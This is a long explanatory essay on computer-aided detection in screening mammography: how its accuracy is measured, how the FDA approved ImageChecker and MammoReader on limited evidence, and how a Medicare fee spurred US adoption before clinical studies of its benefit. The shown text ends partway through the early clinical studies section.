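# Lessons from AI decision aids adopted before outcome evidence existed

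## Breast screening, computer prompts and how they are judged

A decision aid is software that gives a professional information or advice about a case while the professional keeps the decision. One aid with a long record in medicine, computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) so that the radiologist looks at them again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved the first such system, ImageChecker, in 1998, according to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. American clinics went on to use CAD on most screening mammograms before large studies measured its effect on radiologists' accuracy and found little or no benefit. Hospitals have since adopted many newer aids, from sepsis alerts to chatbots, which raise the same question of whether they help. The dispute over CAD centers on a few numbers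 that can be understood only by knowing how breast screening works.

### From the X-ray to the diagnosis

A screening mammogram is a routine examination of a woman who has no symptoms, usually four images, two of each breast. Many countries set up screening programmes after Swedish randomised trials found that screening reduced deaths from breast cancer. Experts still argue over the benefits and harms of screening, as Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) note in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. The radiologist looks for masses, for microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium, sometimes the only sign of a cancer), and for places where the tissue looks lopsided or pulled out of shape. More than 99 in 100 women screened have no cancer.

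A positive reading leads to a recall for further tests, not a diagnosis. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) describes the process in the Netherlands. The woman's general practitioner refers her to a hospital breast unit, a surgeon or specialist nurse examines her, and radiologists take more X-ray views if they want them. Ultrasound, an MRI scan or a biopsy (taking a tissue sample with a needle or by surgery) may follow. Of 3,540 women the Dutch radiologists recalled, 1,372 had a biopsy and 698 had cancer.

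American radiologists recall far more women than radiologists in the Dutch region, and on weaker evidence. Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, pooled registry data on 1.84 million American digital mammograms from 2011 to 2018. Radiologists recalled women after 189,552 of them, and about one recall in seven led to a biopsy, compared with nearly two in five in the Dutch region. Women recalled but not biopsied had more images taken, waited for a time, and were then reassured.

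### The measures, worked through 1,000 women

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women at a screening clinic, five have breast cancer. The radiologist recalls 100 women, four with cancer and 96 without.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Not recalled | 1 | 899 | 900 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The 96 are false positives. Every standard measure of a mammogram reading is one cell of this table divided by another. The figures are invented but close to the real American ones.

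| Measure | Definition | Example | US digital mammography (Onega and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Recalls ÷ all screens | 100/1,000 = 10% | 10.3% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers among recalls, per 1,000 screens | 4 | 5.3 |
| Sensitivity | Recalled women with cancer ÷ all women with cancer | 4/5 = 80% | 87.6% |
| Specificity | Women without cancer not recalled ÷ all women without cancer | 899/995 = 90.4% | 90.2% |
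| Positive predictive value | Cancers among recalls ÷ recalls | 4/100 = 4% | 5.2% |

Sensitivity is calculated only from the women who have cancer, and few screened women do. In a group with five cancers, detecting one more or one fewer changes sensitivity by 20 percentage points. A clinic that screens 10,000 women in a year sees about 50 cancers, and a tool that caught an extra one in twenty of them would change the result for two or three women, too few to distinguish from chance. Studies of CAD therefore needed hundreds of thousands of mammograms, and small studies could disagree even when nobody had made a mistake.

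The fifth woman has cancer, but the radiologist does not recall her, so she gets a negative result. If she finds a lump eight months later, she has an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next is due. The count depends on how long women are followed. Onega and colleagues followed women for up to 12 months and found 0.8 missed cancers per 1,000 screens, while Coolen and colleagues followed them for the two years between Dutch screens and found 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000. Longer follow-up also lowers measured sensitivity, because cancers that were tiny or absent on the day of the screen have time to surface. Not every interval cancer is a reader's error. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* cites reviews in which 16% to 27% of interval cancers had left some visible trace on the earlier films.

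These measures also depend on what counts as a cancer. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, and some cases would never become invasive. The American registries count it as cancer, according to the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Benchmarks for Screening Mammography* page, and it made up 27% of the cancers that digital screening detected. So one of the four detected cancers in the example is probably DCIS. If it would never have become invasive, finding it still raises the detection rate, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value, but the woman gets treatment she did not need.

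Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how suspicious an image has to look before the radiologist acts. Suppose the radiologist gives all 1,000 women a suspicion score, and the five women with cancer score higher than 990, 980, 960, 930 and 600, respectively, of the 995 women without it. Recalling the 100 highest scorers catches four cancers, as in the table. A stricter radiologist who recalled only the 38 highest scorers would catch three, for a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96.5%. Catching all five would take 400 recalls and lower specificity to 60%.

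The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (100% minus specificity) at every possible cut-off. The area under it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. It equals the share of all pairs, one woman with cancer and one without, in which the woman with cancer has the higher score. The example has 5 × 995 = 4,975 such pairs. The woman with cancer scores higher in 990 + 980 + 960 + 930 + 600 = 4,460 of them, so the area is about 0.90. The area is useful for comparing readers who differ in caution, but it includes parts of the curve with cut-offs no clinic would use, such as the one with 400 recalls. A tool can therefore increase the area while worsening performance at the cut-off radiologists use.

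### One reader or two

One radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram in the United States, whereas the norm in Europe is double reading, by two radiologists. Azavedo and colleagues report that, under European guidance, programmes should recall no more than 5% of women. They found recall rates of 8% to 12% in the American studies they reviewed.

When the two readers disagree, many programmes send the case to a consensus meeting. In the screening data behind *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, such meetings discussed 6.3% of 22,673 mammograms, and 3.1% of the women came back for tests. The Dutch region that Coolen and colleagues studied instead recalled any woman whom either radiologist flagged, which makes the second reader's contribution easy to isolate. Across 99,013 mammograms, the first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second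 reader, who did not know the first one's verdict, recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reading raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 mammograms and false positives from 23.4 to 28.7.

I take the direction of that result to be solid, but its size is less certain.

Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that the first readers knew a colleague would read the same mammograms after them, and might have read differently alone. In a smaller study of 28,636 women, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, double reading found 148 cancers and single reading 137, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra Dutch cancers also tended to be less aggressive, and some might never have caused harm. A quarter were DCIS, and 59% of the invasive ones were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of the invasive cancers the first reader found.

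Double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, finds more cancers, but most American clinics did not do it. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for a CAD system called Second Look put the gain in sensitivity at 5% to 15% and added that the practice was "not commonly performed". Manufacturers offered software in place of the second reader. The FDA's summary for a competing system, MammoReader, which Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* page reproduces, describes that system as an alternative to double reading by two radiologists.

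### How CAD works

Second Look is a good specimen of the older generation, because the FDA summary sets out its workings in some detail.

1. An operator feeds the developed films into a scanner, where a laser beam turns each one into a digital image. (Digital mammography later made this step unnecessary.)
2. Filters pick out candidate spots. One brings up small bright points that could be calcium. Another works on a coarser copy of the image and brings up bright, roughly round patches that could be masses.
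3. The software computes features of each candidate. It analyses the shape of the bright points, groups those that lie within 3 millimetres of a neighbour, keeps groups of more than three, and calculates how their positions and brightness vary. For the patches it compares size and approximate shape with reference values.
4. A classifier weighs each candidate's estimated likelihood of cancer against the other candidates from the same woman's images, and passes on the likeliest set.
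5. The system prints small copies of the images with its prompts on them: rectangles for clusters of calcium, ellipses for masses.

The radiologist first reads the original films and decides whether to recall the woman, and only then checks the printout and looks again at each marked place on the films. The instructions forbid basing the decision on the printout itself and do not require a second look where it shows no marks.

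That order of work assumes that radiologists miss cancers because they overlook them, which is only sometimes true. In other cases, according to the prompt study already mentioned, the radiologist sees the abnormality and dismisses it, so a prompt only marks something the radiologist has already judged. Many prompts also fall on healthy tissue, so radiologists have to dismiss most of them anyway.

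Engineers chose the features in these systems by hand, whereas later deep-learning mammography software learns its own from large sets of images. Hand-made rules suit some signs of cancer better than others. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, explain that calcium stands out sharply from its background, while spiky-edged masses and distorted tissue vary much more in appearance. They cite a study of 115 cancers that radiologists had missed, in which CAD marked 86% of the calcifications and 73% of the masses. CAD did better on the less common sign, as only 15% to 20% of the cancers that screening detects show up as microcalcifications, according to Azavedo and colleagues.

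### From accurate software to healthier patients

A detection figure such as 86% describes the software, but the software affects patients only through a radiologist. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) gives the classic account of how technical performance relates to patient benefit. It sets out six levels: the technical quality of the images, the accuracy of the readings, the effect on the doctor's diagnostic thinking, the effect on the treatment plan, the effect on the patient's health, and the costs and benefits to society. Success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it.

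The accuracy of a decision aid can be tested at three levels. The simplest test runs the software alone on past cases with known diagnoses. In a reader study, clinicians read a chosen set of past cases with and without the software. Investigators usually include a high proportion of cancers, because 1,000 mammograms would include only five at screening rates. This badly distorts some measures. For example, if the radiologist from the earlier example read mammograms from 500 women with cancer and 500 without, at the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would rise from 4% to 89%. Readers who expect cancer in every other case may also behave differently than they do in a clinic, so accuracy in ordinary practice needs a separate study. Only studies of the effects on treatment and health provide outcome evidence, meaning evidence of what happens to patients when a tool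 is in ordinary use.

MammoReader did well when tested alone, but its detection rate did not predict how it would affect radiologists' recall rate. The software marked at least one cancerous region in 89.3% of 465 cancer cases. In a study of 300 screening examinations, ten radiologists made 1,500 readings with the software and 1,500 without it. They recalled 15.1% of cases without it and 18.1% with it, an increase of a fifth, according to the summary that Innolitics reproduces. At ordinary screening rates, 300 examinations contain one or two cancers, so the study could not establish whether the additional recalls had any benefit.

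Judging a tool on accuracy alone is reasonable if trials have already shown that early detection saves lives and the extra cancers the tool finds resemble the ones in those trials. Detecting more cancers early should then save more lives, and another trial with deaths as its endpoint would take many years. If the extra cancers are mostly harmless DCIS, detection goes up and nobody lives longer. Interval cancers, which surface between screens, offer a partial check, because a tool that catches dangerous cancers sooner should leave fewer of them. Not all programmes track them. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, a 2023 review, found the recall rate in all 11 breast-screening guidelines it covered and the interval cancer rate in seven.

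How much of this a manufacturer must show before sale, the premarket evidence, depends in the United States on the legal route.

- Premarket approval requires the manufacturer to demonstrate independently that the device is safe and effective, as FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains.
- 510(k) clearance requires a comparison instead: the manufacturer must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, with clinical data only where appropriate.
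- The De Novo route, in the description given by FDA's *Step 3*, takes types of device that nobody has marketed in the United States before but whose technology and safety profile are by now reasonably well understood.

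## Approval, payment and spread in the United States, 1996 to 2018

### The 1996 workshop

By 1996 manufacturers had begun sending the FDA applications for software that did part of a doctor's diagnostic work, and the agency had no guidance for the staff who reviewed them. On 26 January it held a public workshop in Rockville, Maryland, where it asked attendees which features of such software should determine how closely the agency regulated it, and how to measure the software's performance. Several of the thirteen outside speakers worked for companies whose machines read Pap smears, which are cell samples examined for signs of cervical cancer.

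Harry Burke of New York Medical College answered the question about performance by arguing that a diagnosis is a prediction, so diagnostic software is a prediction device. According to the FDA's meeting summary (1996), he concluded that such software "is assessed in terms of its accuracy, not its efficacy".

Burke's argument has some merit, because whether a correct prediction helps a patient depends on the doctor and the treatment, and the software's maker controls neither. But with CAD, the radiologist makes the prediction that matters, so even someone who accepts the argument should want to know how accurate radiologists are when they use the software.

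Other speakers made similar requests. John Kennedy, a statistical consultant, wanted evaluations to compare the same patients with and without the device. David Zahniser of Cytyc, a Pap smear company, wanted trials to have the same disease prevalence as routine practice, because too many abnormal cases change how vigilant readers are. He also wanted trials to have two arms, so that the extra care people take in any trial would affect both equally. Stanley Lapidus of Tufts University thought that if a device discriminated less well than a human, its label should include that fact, since users would otherwise take FDA approval to mean that the device was better.

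Paul Krieger worked at Corning Clinical Laboratories, a buyer of Pap smear technology. He expected the new machines to improve testing, but he feared that marketing and press coverage would push laboratories to adopt them before complete efficacy data existed. New standards of care might then arise "by default" while outcome studies were scarce. He also worried that people who read slides with a machine's help would grow complacent, and he suggested that the FDA require studies after approval. Although he was discussing cervical cancer, nobody at the meeting came closer to describing what later happened with mammograms.

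Robert Schmidt of the University of Chicago argued for CAD in mammography and called its introduction inevitable. He said that radiologists miss an estimated 30% of breast cancers present, and that only about 5% of American practices had a second reader to catch some of them. Software could by then mark about 85% of cancers, with one or two false prompts per image. His department had run its own system on more than 5,000 mammograms. In an analysis of the first 1,149 patients, the system had marked 86% of the cancers that screening detected. In retrospective tests, it also marked about half of the lesions that radiologists had missed.

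In the afternoon discussion, participants described false prompts as a natural feature of these systems and thought training and experience would take care of them. They also thought a system that only aids a diagnosis should not have to meet the same standards as one that makes it. That is reasonable if the professional reliably corrects the software's mistakes, but an experiment was needed to test whether radiologists could do so several times per patient and hundreds of times a week.

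### ImageChecker

R2 Technology, a Californian company, was founded in 1993 to market the University of Chicago's CAD technology, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998). It applied for approval of ImageChecker in December 1997, and the FDA record shows that it had approval by 26 June 1998. R2 had chosen premarket approval, the most demanding of the American routes, and the FDA kept CAD on that route until 2020. R2 chose it partly because it hoped that the FDA would hold its competitors to the same process and that those with less money would drop out.

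The FDA's outside radiology advisers unanimously backed the application for ImageChecker (The Gray Sheet, *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*). The FDA (1998) announced that ImageChecker had improved radiologists' detection rate "from approximately 80 out of 100 cancers to almost 88". The manufacturer had run the studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms.

Judging by the rest of the announcement and a study published two years later, the comparison of 80 cancers found without the software and 88 with it seems to rest on a review of old mammograms, not a count of what radiologists found while using the software. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Warren Burhenne et al., 2000) describes how researchers collected mammograms from 13 facilities on which radiologists had detected 1,083 cancers. For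 427 of these cancers, they could also obtain the woman's previous screening mammogram. Knowing the later diagnosis, they could see the cancer on 286 of the 427 earlier mammograms. Panels of radiologists then read those 286 without knowing the diagnosis, and by a statistical rule 115 warranted a recall. The software correctly marked 89 of the 115, or 77%.

From this they estimated the original radiologists' sensitivity at 79%, by dividing the 427 cancers detected by 542, the sum of those 427 and the 115 that someone could have detected a round earlier. The FDA told the public that for every 80 cancers radiologists found, they missed another 20. Radiologists overlooked about half of the missed cancers and saw the other half but took them for benign. Software that marks 77% of the 10 overlooked cancers adds 7.7 to the 80, for a total of 87.7, or "almost 88".

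The agency did not publish this calculation, so the match could be a coincidence. If the figure did come from it, 88 in 100 is the share of cancers that radiologists would have detected if they had recalled every woman whose overlooked cancer ImageChecker marked, not a rate that any group of radiologists achieved with the software.

One part of the study observed 14 radiologists at work. They recalled 8.3% of women before their clinics installed the system and 7.6% afterwards. Warren Burhenne and colleagues concluded that CAD could have prevented 77% of the misses without raising the recall rate.

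The two parts of that conclusion come from different people reading different films, and an unchanged recall rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Among 1,000 women with five cancers, raising detection from 80% to 88% means recalling 0.4 more women with cancer, a change too small to notice among about 80 recalls. The recall rate would therefore have stayed flat whether the radiologists acted on the few correct prompts and dismissed the rest, or dismissed nearly all of them. Only a count of the cancers they found could distinguish these possibilities, but the comparison was of recalls.

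The collection included only cancers that a later screening mammogram had detected, so it excluded interval cancers, the kind that a tool most needs to catch.

Some radiologists were lukewarm from the start. Edward Sickles, chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging that ImageChecker, which cost $179,500, was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

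### MammoReader

The FDA's review of a competing product, MammoReader, shows most clearly what the agency accepted. Intelligent Systems Software of Florida submitted the product, and the FDA approved it on 15 January 2002. The summary that Innolitics reproduces describes two clinical studies. One was the ten-reader test, in which recall rose from 15.1% to 18.1%. The other examined how many cancers the software might have helped detect earlier.

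For that study, the company gathered 327 women with cancer from six clinical sites. Each had an earlier screening mammogram, taken up to 31 months before, that a radiologist had read as negative. Three experienced radiologists looked at each woman's earlier and later films and the reports on both. They judged whether the cancer was already visible on the earlier film and, if so, whether they would have recalled her if something had drawn their attention to it. The review's term for such a lesion is "actionable". The company then ran the software on the earlier films.

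| Radiologists who judged the lesion actionable | Earlier films | Of these, marked by MammoReader | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 53 | 39 | 1 |
| Two of three | 56 | 41 | 2/3 |
| One of three | 56 | 26 | 1/3 |
| Weighted total | 109 | 75 | |

The weights reflect how likely a radiologist would be to agree with the prompt. Cancers in 75 of the 327 cases (23%) could have been found an average of 14 months earlier. The review's main finding became that about a quarter of women with breast cancer and a previous negative mammogram "could have had their cancers discovered earlier".

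FDA staff acknowledged in their review that the percentage "may be overestimated" because the radiologists judged the films in hindsight, knowing where the cancer was. They also acknowledged that a prompt helps "only if the radiologist agrees" that the marked place is suspicious. The table shows that the software marked 74% of the lesions that all three radiologists thought actionable and 46% of those that only one did. It therefore missed a larger share of the less obvious lesions, where a tired or hurried reader might most want help.

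In the ten-reader test, the software put 1,099 prompts on 300 ordinary screening examinations, and the company assumed that virtually all were false. Each radiologist read 150 of the examinations with the software and the other 150 without it. Six recalled more women with the software, three recalled fewer, and one recalled the same number. There were 45 more recalls with the software than without, and three radiologists, with one, four and five years' experience, accounted for 43 of them. Two of those three recalled about one woman in five without the software and three in ten with it. The individual figures are noisy because each radiologist read different examinations with and without the software, but the spread gives little reason to think that prompts affect every radiologist in the same way.

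Four of the ten also recorded cases in which a prompt led them to recall a woman they would otherwise not have recalled. They recorded nine, but the notes were optional, so there may have been more.

Together, the studies established that the software often marks cancers that radiologists have missed, and that radiologists who see its prompts recall more women. They did not establish whether the additional women recalled are the ones with the missed cancers. At the rate in the ten-reader test, the software would produce about 3,700 prompts for every 1,000 women screened. If the radiologist has found four of the five cancers among those women unaided, at most one or two of the prompts mark the remaining cancer. The benefit depends on the radiologist acting on those prompts and dismissing the rest. Recalls also rise by 30 per 1,000 women, and even if the woman with the missed cancer is always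 among those 30, the other 29 do not have cancer.

The company could have tested this with a reader study, which needs only a few hundred cases. It already had 327 earlier films with known outcomes. It could have mixed them with films from healthy women, given them to radiologists who did not know which were which, and counted the correct and incorrect recalls with and without prompts. The FDA did not require such a study. It judged the rise in recalls acceptable "considering the improvement in earlier detection", which the company had estimated but not observed. It also did not send the application to its advisory panel, because the information largely duplicated what the panel had reviewed before. In effect, the evidence for ImageChecker had become the model for its competitors' applications.

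### "An additional 30,500"

R2 meanwhile raised its public estimate of how many more cancers its product could help detect early. In the spring of 2000, company executives believed the newest version could lead to early detection of another 14,200 cancers for every 100,000 found by mammography, as Diagnostic Imaging's *New version of R2 Technology's CAD system clears FDA* (2000) reported. A few days later, the FDA approved a change to the efficacy claim on the label, as recorded in the agency's *Analyzer, Medical Image* (2000). By March 2001, the company's estimate had risen to 20,500, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology hits million mark* (2001).

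The label itself apparently went further. The agency approved new wording on 11 February 2002, and FDA's *Analyzer, Medical Image* (2002) gives both versions. Under the old wording, for every 100,000 cancers currently detected by screening, ImageChecker "could result in early detection of an additional 30,500". Under the new wording, it could lead to earlier detection of "up to 23.4%" of currently detected cancers (95% confidence interval 19.4% to 27.4%) in women who had had a screening mammogram 9 to 24 months earlier.

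The company's claim appears to have fallen by a quarter, probably because the denominator changed while the estimate stayed the same. Suppose screening has detected cancer in 100 women, and the software would have marked an actionable sign on the previous film for 23.4 of them but not for the other 76.6. Dividing 23.4 by 100 gives the new claim, while dividing 23.4 by 76.6 gives 0.305, or 30,500 per 100,000.

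The confidence interval on the label suggests that the 30,500 came from the 427 earlier films that Warren Burhenne and colleagues had collected. A sample of that size gives exactly the same interval if the software marked 100 of the films. They had reported 89 with the original software, and a newer version could well have reached 100. The FDA did not explain the change, so this is a reconstruction. It does not fit the 20,500 that R2 quoted in 2001, and one of the two numbers may be a misprint, but no other source for 30,500 is apparent.

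If the reconstruction is right, the old denominator was wrong. The 100 should have included the 23.4 women, because screening "currently detects" their cancers too, only one round late. The word "additional" was also misleading, because it suggested cancers that would otherwise go unfound, though screening eventually found all of them. The new wording corrected both errors and limited the claim to women with a recent earlier mammogram. It kept the word "could", however, and like the old claim, it still depends on radiologists acting on the right prompts.

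In October 2002, AuntMinnie's *R2 beefs up software, workflow capabilities* (2002) reported another FDA-approved claim, that using ImageChecker had reduced missed cancers by at least 33.6%. The past tense suggests that someone had measured the reduction, but the notice did not name a study.

A study of the product in use should have existed by then. R2 submitted a protocol for one in December 1998, six months after the approval, and the agency accepted it on 10 February 1999. The public statement in FDA's *Analyzer, Medical Image* (1999) is a single line approving the "proposed post approval study protocol". It does not give the study's design, the number of women or a completion date. No results seem to have been published. R2 may have reported to the agency privately, but a clinic deciding whether to buy the system could not have learned anything from such a report.

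### The fee

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, paid a fixed maximum for a screening mammogram, $69.23 in 2001. A clinic that bought a CAD system for nearly $200,000 could not charge Medicare extra for using it. Manufacturers of new breast-imaging equipment raised the problem with Congress.

Most of the public dispute was about digital mammography. In September 2000 members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to pay more for it, with support from equipment makers and the Susan G. Komen Breast Cancer Foundation, a patients' group. The American College of Radiology opposed the bills, though its members stood to gain. Its chairman, Harvey Neiman, wrote to Congress that the change could suggest that "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" were deciding what was medically appropriate, as quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography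 payments bill splits vendors and ACR*. The college wanted independent researchers to advise on new technologies first, but did not object to higher payments for mammograms in general.

In section 104 of the Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000, titled "Modernization of Screening Mammography Benefit", Congress raised payment for digital mammograms and added $15 for technologies that convert film to digital form. The Health Care Financing Administration, which ran Medicare, set out the billing rules in *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001). From 1 April 2001, a clinic could bill up to $84.23 for a film "analyzed for potential abnormalities", 22% more than for the film alone, and the rules did not make payment depend on results.

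Fenton and colleagues (2010) examined how the provision came about in *Diffusion of Computer-Aided Mammography After Mandated Medicare Coverage*. According to Health Imaging's *AIM*, they found that manufacturers considered Medicare coverage critical and had lobbied for it, and that members of Congress may have feared seeming to deny women an advance against breast cancer. Congress had also closed its technology assessment office in 1995, so it had no independent body of its own to consult.

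The $15 payment was a stopgap that lasted nine months. From January 2002, under the rules in CMS's *Medicare Carriers Manual* (2001), Medicare paid for CAD through a separate billing code, 76085, which clinics could use only alongside the code for a screening mammogram. (CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, is the later name of the Health Care Financing Administration.) A second code covered CAD on diagnostic mammograms, which investigate a symptom or an abnormal finding. In March 2003 the screening fee rose to $19.13. AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) breaks this down into $3.31 for the radiologist's second look, on which the whole benefit depended, and $15.82 for the equipment and the staff who run it. About five-sixths of the fee therefore went to the machine's owner.

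From April 2003, clinics could also claim the fee with digital mammograms, according to the billing charts in CMS's *Manualization of Payment Change for Diagnostic Mammography and Diagnostic Computer Aided Detection* (2005).

### From one screen in twenty to three in four

Three studies measured the spread of CAD. Fenton and colleagues used cancer-registry and Medicare records of women aged 68 to 89. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) counted claims in Medicare's national fee-for-service databases. A third group telephoned mammography facilities in 2008, 2011 and 2016. It drew a random sample of 400 from about 8,500 facilities, according to MedImaging International's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017). Radiology Business reports the results.

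| Year | Share using CAD | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% | Medicare screening mammograms, ages 68 to 89 | Fenton and colleagues |
| 2003 | 26.9% | Medicare screening mammograms, ages 68 to 89 | Fenton and colleagues |
| 2004 | 39% | Medicare screening mammograms | *How widely is computer-aided detection used* |
| 2008 | 74% | Medicare screening mammograms | *How widely is computer-aided detection used* |
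| 2008 | 91.4% | Digital mammography facilities | Radiology Business |
| 2011 | 90.2% | Digital mammography facilities | Radiology Business |
| 2016 | 92.3% | Digital mammography facilities | Radiology Business |

The last three rows count facilities rather than women and leave out those that still used film in the earlier years, so the jump from 74% to 91.4% within 2008 reflects a change of measure. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of Medicare screening mammograms rose only from 5.73 to 5.83 million, while the number read with CAD rose from 2.26 to 4.31 million. Use had not fallen by 2016, although the researchers who ran the telephone survey had expected it to because large registry studies had by then found no gain in accuracy.

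### Did the fee do it?

The timing suggests that Medicare payment helped spread CAD. It had been on sale for almost three years before Medicare paid for it, and radiologists used it on fewer than one in twenty screening mammograms in 2001. By 2003, they used it on more than one in four. Joshua Fenton told Health Imaging that "its use skyrocketed after Congress mandated coverage."

Buying the machine also made financial sense for a busy clinic. Fenton estimated that a clinic would recover the purchase price after about 5,000 mammograms, and that the fee was then "money in the bank" (quoted in Nafziger, 2010, *Adoption de DAO vers le haut après décision d'assurance d'Assurance-maladie*). That seems optimistic, because at Medicare's fee of $19.13, 5,000 mammograms bring in $96,000, about half of what an ImageChecker sold for in 2000. Either prices had fallen a lot or some insurers paid more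 than Medicare did. At the 2000 price, a clinic would need closer to 10,000 mammograms, not counting the cost of running the machine. A large clinic could still do that many in a year or two, but a small one might take most of a decade.

Nafziger also gives reasons to doubt that payment caused the adoption. The study shows only that coverage and adoption rose together, and greater awareness of the product or better evidence for it could also have increased adoption. Radiologists may not have gained financially either, because staff had to feed each film into the scanner and radiologists who spent time checking prompts read fewer mammograms in a day.

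R2's business was already doubling within a year before clinics could bill Medicare for using its systems. The company had about 100 systems in service in May 2000 and about 200 in the United States by early 2001. Buyers may have been anticipating the fee, which Congress had passed in December 2000. Growth then continued at about the same pace. R2 sold its 500th system in July 2002, according to an AuntMinnie headline, and passed 1,000 in the United States and Canada in September 2003, as AuntMinnie's *R2 nabs Alaska install, 1,000 mark for ImageChecker* (2003) reported. Doubling every year or so is common for a new product, but the fee may have sustained that growth by persuading less enthusiastic clinics, which would not have spent $200,000 on a system without it.

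R2 began selling in Europe in 1997, a year before it could sell in the United States. By early 2001 it had placed only 10 systems in Europe, mostly at research sites, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 lays plans to enter European mammography CAD market*. The Medicare fee cannot explain the twentyfold difference from the United States, because it had not yet started. Some of the difference reflects R2's decision to concentrate its marketing on the United States, but European programmes also had less need for a substitute for a second reader because they already used double reading.

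The American shortage of second readers, which Schmidt had stressed at the 1996 workshop, explains why American radiologists wanted something like CAD, but not why they wanted it so much more in 2003 than in 2001. A general shortage of radiologists would have made CAD less attractive, because radiologists used it after their ordinary reading, which added to their work.

Fear of lawsuits over missed breast cancers also cannot explain the timing of the rise in CAD use, because radiologists had that fear long before 2001. A missed breast cancer was the most common ground for a malpractice suit in the United States, with judgments averaging $300,000. In June 2001 the chairman of The Doctors' Company, a national malpractice insurer, wrote that the prospect of fewer such suits was "added incentive" to evaluate ImageChecker. Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 sticks to high road in marketing CAD device* (2001),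 which quotes him, also reports that law firms had contacted R2 to ask how the device worked. The company refused to sell to them and kept legal risk out of its advertising. Fear of lawsuits may help to explain why so few clinics later gave CAD up, since a radiologist who had switched the software off would not want to explain that decision in court.

Digital mammography arrived too late to start the rise in CAD use but probably sustained it. In November 2001, the FDA approved ImageChecker for use with a General Electric digital system, according to FDA's *Analyzer, Medical Image* (2001), but Medicare did not pay for CAD on digital images until April 2003. The climb to 27% therefore came mostly from clinics where staff scanned films for CAD. Use rose from 39% to 74% in the later years, when digital equipment removed the need for scanning and CAD software ran automatically on images the clinic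 already had.

The difference in CAD use between private offices and hospitals is only weak evidence of a financial motive. If owners were chasing the fee, private offices would be expected to use CAD more. In 2008 they did, but not by much, using it on 81% of Medicare screening mammograms compared with 70% in hospitals. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* attributes the growth to radiologists' wish to find more cancers. That wish and the fee could both have contributed. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Mammography and Beyond* (2001), a coverage decision does not guarantee that a technology will be adopted, because doctors must also believe that it helps their patients and be able to recover its cost. American radiologists had grounds for that belief from 1998, when the FDA told them that CAD could raise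 detection from 80 cancers in 100 to 88. The fee covered the cost. On balance, the fee looks like the main reason CAD spread so fast and so widely, though not the reason radiologists wanted it.

### The end of the separate fee

Medicare paid separately for CAD until the end of 2016. The code for the screening add-on changed from 76085 to 76083 in 2004 and to 77052 in 2007. In January 2017 Medicare dropped the add-on codes and redefined its main mammography codes (G0202 for screening, G0204 and G0206 for diagnostic examinations) to include CAD "when performed". A year later it replaced these with 77067 for screening, 77065 for diagnostic mammograms of one breast and 77066 for diagnostic mammograms of both, again with CAD included. Clinics now received the same amount whether or not they used CAD, so those that already owned a system had nothing to gain by switching it off.

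## The first studies in clinics and why they disagreed, 2001 to 2008

As CAD spread, researchers began to measure how many more cancers radiologists find when they work with the prompts, which the FDA had not required manufacturers to show. They used two designs. In sequential reading, the radiologist reads a mammogram and records an opinion, then sees the prompts and may change that opinion. Any cancer that appears only in the second opinion counts as a gain from CAD. In a before-and-after comparison, researchers compare a clinic's detection and recall rates before and after it installed CAD.

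The best-known sequential study reported that a fifth more cancers were detected, while a much larger before-and-after study reported almost no increase. Differences in design explain part of that disagreement, and small numbers of cancers explain much of the rest.

### Eight extra cancers in Plano

*Screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (Freer and Ulissey, 2001) reported on 12,860 women screened at a community breast center in Plano, Texas. One of two experienced radiologists read each mammogram without ImageChecker, then immediately looked again at the places it had marked.

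| | Before seeing the prompts | After seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 41 | 49 |
| Women recalled | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| Cancers at an early stage (0 or I) | 73% | 78% |
| Biopsies that found cancer | 38% | 38% |

Of the 49 cancers, the radiologists and the software both found 32, the radiologists alone found nine, and the radiologists found the other eight only after the software prompted them, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%*.

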